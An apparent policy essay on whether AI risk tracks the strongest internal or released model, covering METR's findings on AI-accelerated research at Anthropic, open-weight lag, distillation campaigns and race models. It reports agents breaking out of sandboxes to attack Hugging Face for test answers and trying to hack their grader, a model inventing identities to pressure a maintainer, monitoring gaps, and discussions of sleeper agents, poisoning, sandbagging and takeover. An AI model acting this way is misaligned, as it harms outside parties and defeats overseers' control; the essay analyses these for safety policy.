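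A constant lag would do little harm, since the public trend would have the right slope and only run late. But suppose the lag between building a model and releasing it grows from two months to four over a year. The public would see only ten months of progress in those 12 months, so the trend would look a sixth slower than it is. Outsiders could easily mistake a growing lag for a slowdown in research.

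The size of a training run is also a poor guide to how capable a model is, even for an outsider who knows exactly how many chips Anthropic used. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the computing power used to train Claude models, and Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability.

The public depends on what companies choose to reveal. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that information about AI technology and its risks has come mainly from the developers. METR's study of Anthropic was a partial exception. It drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could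 not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Companies have a reason to keep such figures private. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but says he published it because shared safety measures were more urgent. He and Kaplan were also arguing about whether developers should agree on limits to loss, so they chose figures relevant to that question and did not set out to report the gap. Mowshowitz has called on Google and every other frontier developer to publish their numbers too, even if nobody can compare them between companies at first, because the trend across each company's own models is informative.

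### Anthropic's September proposals

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic proposed three regular measurements of what happens inside AI companies, to narrow what it called "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Wheatley (2026) describes the reasons for each in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

The first is how much AI research is done by AI systems. Anthropic worries that AI could shift from collaborating with researchers to leading the research, for example by deciding its direction. The second is how well people can oversee the AI agents working on a company's systems, now that those agents hand dozens of tasks to other agents. The third is how the company divides its computing power between different uses. Anthropic argues that computing power is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify, which would make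 it useful in any agreement to slow down.

Anthropic published its current values for these measurements. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its internal risk teams have. They would monitor the measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents.

None of the three measurements is a capability score for an unreleased model. Two companies could report the same share of AI-led research, the same quality of oversight and the same division of computing power even if one was a month ahead of its public models and the other was a year ahead. A rise in AI-led research could come from a strong new model, but it could just as well come from staff making better use of an old one.

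To track the gap, outsiders would need to know when each company's best internal model finished training, when staff began using it, and how it scores on tests the company also gives its public models. Anthropic's December figures included some of this information for three models, with dates only to the month. They were a single disclosure, not part of the regular reporting the company had proposed in September. The evaluators could provide the rest if their access covers unreleased models and the company lets them publish the scores.

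## The argument that risk follows the strongest model in existence

A powerful AI model could contribute to a catastrophe without ever going on sale. People who judge risk by the existing frontier rely on four premises:

1. A model can do harm before release by acting outside its limits, after a theft, or in the hands of a few insiders.
2. Companies use their strongest models to speed up AI research, so the unreleased model sets the pace of everything after it.
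3. A model that does research shapes the aims of its successors, so a dangerous flaw may be in place before any release.
4. Outsiders cannot correct what they cannot see.

Events in 2026 supported much of this argument, although the evidence for inherited flaws is still indirect. They also suggest the argument needs correcting, because most of the danger comes from models that someone is running. A trained model that nobody runs adds little risk beyond the chance that it is stolen.

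### Two early warnings

In January 2025, the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind focused on testing models before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. It recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and avoid developing models they could not handle safely.

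Three months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, described two ways internal deployment could go badly wrong. A company might unknowingly automate its research with a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Or rapid progress inside a company might give a small group enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

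By late 2026, unreleased models had attacked outside systems and AI was visibly speeding up AI research, much as these papers had warned. The papers had also warned about stolen models, long-term scheming and secret seizures of power, but no comparable cases of these were publicly known.

### Harm from unreleased models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 of them in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but they cooperated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack to get the answers to the task they were being tested on. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased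 internal model.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Another team found related evidence on June 27, and an outage of the message board triggered a security incident on July 5. The attack came on July 11, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

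Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), nevertheless gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow AI development. He argues that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A rival company's failure prompted this forecast, but Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

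In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 was in limited release, so the public could not use it in that form, but its actions still affected someone with no connection to the test.

One can object that these are failures of containment, and that a company able to keep its agents off the internet can train a strong model without endangering anyone outside. OpenAI did eventually deactivate and quarantine the model responsible for most of the attack. METR had already concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that agents running on the internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without authorization. But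 the agents could not make these deployments highly robust against a company determined to shut them down.

Containment therefore worked, but only after the agents had reached another company's systems. It also depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it had existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. As models become more capable, the same lapse could do more damage.

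### Theft and misuse by insiders

A company can end most of a model's risks by withdrawing it from the public or telling staff to stop using it internally, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore described training as much harder to reverse than release or internal use.

AI Frontiers argues that a foreign government that wants to match the leading company, rather than trail it by some months, has to steal the newest internal model. It cites a security scale from the research organization RAND that runs from level one, which deters hobbyists, to level five, which withstands the world's best attackers. Google said its Gemini 2.5 model met level two. Past breaches show that the companies are vulnerable. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government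 employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. No outsider obtained a frontier model's weights in either case, so theft remains plausible but has no major example.

METR acknowledged that secrecy offers some protection against theft, because a thief may not know that a model exists. But secrecy also makes misuse by insiders harder to detect. An employee could use a model for ideological or personal reasons, and METR argued that most people would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a system.

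The worst version of this is a seizure of power. Someone who wants to take control of a country normally needs help from many people, and some of them will refuse or reveal the plan. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of those people's work. In its plans for highly automated research, Anthropic intends to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by both people and AI systems. This can catch a rogue employee, but it protects much less against whoever controls the monitoring.

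### How a model speeds up the next one

Companies' strongest models also affect the world indirectly, through the research that leads to later models. The feedback loop has five steps:

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its researchers.
2. The model writes code and helps with experiments, so the researchers can test more ideas each month.
3. Some of those ideas let the company get more capability from the same number of chips.
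4. The company uses these improvements to train a stronger model.
5. The researchers switch to the stronger model and work faster still.

Selling the model is not part of the loop, although the income helps pay for chips. Companies also have reason to want the loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market prospectus as treating "closing the loop" as its core business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

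The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

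METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimates depend on which data one uses:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
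| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in roughly two years at its earlier rate. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how well they carry over to messier work.

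The acceleration is also easier to see when the data include unreleased models. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but the data from internal models rule that out. Someone who tracked only the most capable released models could have missed the acceleration.

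### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. She starts from the product

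effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

where a compute multiplier is an improvement in methods that has the same effect as adding chips. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To reach four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers have to contribute three. Progress in methods must therefore triple for overall progress to double. If methods already contributed twice as much as chips, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

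Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which makes good ideas harder to find. Cotra therefore puts the current effect on labor at perhaps 10 times. This would be like giving every researcher ten working days per calendar day, which is worth much more than giving each one nine assistants.

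Anthropic's staff informally report a similar effect, about twelvefold, from using internal models, but this is weak confirmation. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people often answer such questions inaccurately.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have made a researcher there more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Even on his assumptions, an eightfold increase in code means far less than an eightfold increase in research.

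### Where the loop could stall

The loop keeps accelerating only if AI speeds up researchers by more than the work grows from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months to develop. If each generation makes researchers twice as fast and the next requires one and a half times as much work, the following two generations take 9 months and 6.75 months. If each generation makes researchers only one and a half times as fast and the next requires twice as much work, those two generations take 16 months and then more than 21, even though AI is still speeding up the research.

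Computing power is the most obvious limit, since an idea is of little use until someone has tested it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula close to Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labor with the same research compute speeds up progress only about 3.5 times. A company whose researchers work faster therefore has good reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli argues that after accounting for this, AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%. METR found that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not refute his argument, which is about the chips researchers use for experiments.

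His objection affects how to slow the loop more than whether it exists. Even if AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, its contribution could be large. But if research depends heavily on chips, it would slow when chips run short, and a limit on research computing would slow the loop more than METR's estimate implies.

Human judgment could be another bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding instantaneous, output can at most double unless AI also helps with the other half. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests that people then test more ideas but find good ones about as often. METR's interviews support part of this concern, since they indicate that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

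METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks, along with forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would lead to superintelligence within a year. That would require one company's recent trend to continue despite every limit described above, so it is more a possibility to prepare for than a reliable forecast. However, informed skeptics have already underestimated the loop once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

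### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

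Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. That assessment is compatible with the decision, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a particular model.

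Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is complete. A company that waits for the scores may act too late. Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The company had come close to the threshold in the summer. Its public August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible in the private version. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models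 was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

The threshold is about acceleration, so a company can meet it without having a dangerous model. Still, meeting it shows that a company can reach a level of risk it regards as important without launching a model.

The strongest model in existence determines how fast the loop can run, whether the gap between it and the best released model is large or zero, because a company uses the best model it has and has it before its customers do. The loop doesn't depend on secrecy and would run just as well if that model were public. Public models can help with research too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found quick progress in the relevant abilities of models that anyone can use. If Anthropic's staff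 had to switch to Fable 5.2, they would lose three to four months of progress but could continue most of their work.

### How a flaw could pass to the next model

An AI that helps build its successor can influence what the successor does. It might write training code, generate training examples or design the reward model, a program that scores the new model's answers so that training can reinforce the good ones. A mistake or a hidden preference in any of these could end up in the new model.

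The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) uses this point to argue that by the time a model is released, it is too late to prevent a takeover. In its example, a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model. The takeover happens after the release, but the older model's aims have already shaped those of the new one. Before release, the new model may already be able to fake good behavior in safety tests or outmaneuver the people who want to keep it off the market. Competition would also push the company to release it, and even if the company resisted, the model might escape or someone might steal it.

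In its early 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other models, Anthropic examines whether a model could poison the training data of future models or hide backdoors in code to help misaligned successors. It also considers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. Anthropic analyzed these as possibilities and did not report that any had occurred.

Experiments show that parts of this mechanism are feasible. AI Frontiers describes a 2024 study in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test but misbehaved under specific conditions. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. People planted the flaws in both studies. Neither study shows that a model would choose to do this to its successor, or could do so without its developers noticing.

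A flaw can also spread without any such plan. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. If agents succeeded at this during reinforcement learning, the training algorithm would reward cheating and make it more common in the next version.

The best reply is that people still control the most important parts of training and can test each model before relying on it. METR's finding about the limits of autonomous AI research supports this, so the premise is weaker for the models of 2026 than for those that may follow. But human control is less effective when there is too much to check. Unless Anthropic's staff can review code eight times as fast as before, each line now gets less human attention.

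### What outsiders could not find out

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, and they spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could not read all of the evidence, which included well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

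OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Jackson and Ford report that the investigators could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterward. They had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the agents. They got a much more complete dataset only near the end, and Greenblatt wrote that it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do.

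Finding the cause of such behavior requires more than transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for signs of how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR also suggests removing parts of the data and retraining to see whether the behavior changes. Outsiders can at least try to reproduce the problem in a public model, but with an unreleased one they need the company's help even for that.

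A defender of the companies could argue that insiders are better placed to correct mistakes and have strong reasons to do so. OpenAI's staff had the information they needed, but they failed to put it together for weeks. More observers would not guarantee a better result, but they would include people who do not depend on the company's success. Publishing everything would also create dangers, and METR itself accepts that transparency can conflict with security.

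Companies can address part of the problem by giving outsiders confidential access. With such access at Anthropic, METR found a faster pace than the public August report had suggested. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

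### Fewer users and fewer copies

An unreleased model may be dangerous, but it is less likely to be used to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon than a released model of the same strength. A company can vet and monitor its few thousand employees, while a public model may have many millions of users. Someone who wants to do either of these things is far more likely to be among those users.

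*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that a misaligned AI would need more capability to take over the world from inside a company than after release, when many people and organizations already depend on it. A reader commented that internal models still pose a much greater takeover risk.

The number of people using a model is a poor guide to how many copies of it are running. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, roughly estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer uses. The estimate compares a company with one customer, not with all customers combined, but that much computing power is still enough to run very large groups of agents. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had no customers.

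Risk also depends on what a model can access. A customer's copy might help plan an attack, but it cannot normally change how the company trains the next model. An equally capable internal copy may have access to the company's code and training systems, so it could do more damage through its part in developing later models, even though it has fewer opportunities to do damage elsewhere.

### A model that sits idle

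Suppose a company trains the world's strongest model, then stores the weights and stops running it. The strongest model in existence is now more capable than the last one, but it cannot attack anyone, advise an insider or speed up research while it is not running. The only remaining danger is that someone steals it or later decides to use it.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident came close to this situation. Deactivating and quarantining the unreleased model stopped it from attacking anyone else, although the strongest model in existence was still as capable as before. Risk therefore depends more directly on the strongest model anyone is running than on the strongest model anyone has trained.

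"Running" a model has to include testing and parts of training. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a limit on internal deployment alone might not have covered it. Models also act during reinforcement learning, and METR warned in 2025 that they could misbehave even then, so a company has to consider what a strong agent might do before it finishes training it.

Idle models are also likely to be rare, because a company can gain a lot from using a new model in its own research. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. When companies start using new models that quickly, the strongest model in existence is nearly always the strongest model in use.

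## The argument that risk follows the strongest released model

Until a developer releases an AI model, most people who might misuse it have no access to it, and most rivals cannot test it or learn from it. A release can therefore make a catastrophe more likely by giving the capability to more people and companies (diffusion) and by pushing competitors to move faster and take fewer precautions (race effects).

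There is strong evidence that releases drive diffusion, although the models that spread most freely are months behind the strongest released models. Releases are less closely tied to race effects, because competitors react to what they believe a rival can do, and they can form that belief without a release.

### Why the number of users matters

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described a model that could guide an unskilled person through weapons work that normally takes a PhD in virology. He estimated that making such a model available without safeguards would raise the number of people able to do highly destructive things from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

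Suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 30,000 people are able to, probably none of them would, but if 30 million are able to, about 30 would. For this kind of misuse, access matters at least as much as capability.

### How quickly capabilities become downloadable

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of diffusion, because nobody can control who runs them. Researchers usually measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index from Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, which was 64 days after Anthropic released Fable. By December 3 no stronger open-weight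 model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. One possible reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to well-known tests.

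The UK AI Security Institute found a similar lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks that test a single skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025.

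The lag of open-weight models may not keep narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested the newer GLM-5.3 and put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, a figure Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI had warned that its own result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

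All these figures measure the lag behind the strongest released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Adding the two lags gives a rough forecast. Anthropic's public models will probably match its best internal model of December 2026 three to four months later. If open-weight models then take another two to four months, a model that strong will become available for anyone to download between May and August 2027.

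### How rivals learn from a released model

Many open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. One way to make up for the shortage is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

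The weaker model's developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work or to write tasks for reinforcement learning. All of this requires access to the stronger model, but not to its weights.

Companies often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.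 One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

MiniMax's behavior is the best evidence that distillation follows releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accusations grew over the year. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House memo in April. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. That month, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That was more than nine times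 the total for all three campaigns in the February report. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, replied that the US accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The accusers do have interests at stake, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls. But some evidence comes from China itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job notices, that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models'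 outputs.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

It is much less certain how far behind these developers would be without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried but is weak evidence of how much its model improved.

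The dates of one case suggest that distilling a released model has limits. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic first released Fable on June 9 and suspended it three days later, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had some earlier form of access, it had at most about five weeks to use Fable's answers, with an interruption. Fable could have helped with K3's post-training, but it is unlikely to explain most of what K3 could do.

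Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that if American companies delayed or restricted their releases, some Chinese developers would be set back temporarily and then find other data. Independent developers would lose the most. Large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance would lose less because they have valuable data of their own.

Developers can also use open-weight models to train other models through distillation. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT, and that they may be easier to distill from because developers can modify them. Once an open-weight model has a capability, then, closing access to the closed model that had it first does little to stop the capability from spreading. Restrictions on a closed model matter most in the months before that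 happens.

Rivals can also use a released model for their own research, as Anthropic's staff do with internal ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage, but still favors release on balance. The essay also notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which would let a company sell a model while limiting how much it helps competitors.

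### What safeguards hold back

Safeguards can greatly reduce the abilities that a release makes available, as they did for hacking with Opus 4.8, and they may also limit what rivals can distill from the model. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models in general tests but far behind in hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked models to build attacks on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the American models completed 28.5.

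The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this pattern. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training examples taken from Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have reached through the public versions. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and the best American models had made their own big advance only a few months earlier.

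The copy, however, has weaker protection than the original. K3 attempted the attacks when the testers asked it to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied when asked a few more times. Even when a model has been trained to refuse, anyone with the weights can often reverse that training.

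For someone planning a cyberattack, the most useful public model may therefore be a downloadable one months behind the frontier. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

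### A race between two teams

Besides spreading a capability to rivals, a release can change how carefully they behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

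In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. Their precautions depend on what they know:

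- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both choose s = μ/(2e) = 1, which is full safety.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e) = x/2. Stronger teams can afford to be more careful.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses s = Δ/e = Δ, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team drops all precautions and scores 1.2. The stronger team then has to lower its safety level to 0.4 to avoid falling behind, because 1.6 − 0.4 is also 1.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

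| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anything | If each team knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The last row gives averages weighted by how likely each case is. With private knowledge, the average is ∫(1 − x/2)(x/2)dx from 0 to 2, or 1/3. With public knowledge, it is ∫(1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ from 0 to 1, or 5/12.

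Even in this model, more knowledge sometimes lowers risk. When the second team is far behind, public knowledge of capabilities lets the leader cut fewer corners. The result also depends on the enmity between the teams and how much they gain by cutting corners. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

A public release resembles a move from private to public knowledge, because competitors can test the model and see where they stand. The release can also help them catch up. If distillation raises the weaker team's capability from 0.4 to 1.2, the risk with public knowledge rises from zero to 60%. Diffusion can also bring in new competitors. With five teams and the original values of μ and e, the average risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, so the number of serious competitors matters far more here than what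 they know about each other.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, so even a tiny lead decides everything. Research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the certain victory with a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kA − kB)))

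Here kA and kB are the two scores, e is the mathematical constant 2.718 (no longer enmity), and m measures how decisive a lead is. If A's score is 0.4 higher, its chance of winning is 60% when m is 1 and 98% when m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a side's chance of winning, so both sides remain careful.

Public knowledge has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn they are close will cut corners, while those who learn they are far apart will compete less. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6, because below that the reduction in competition outweighs the corner-cutting.

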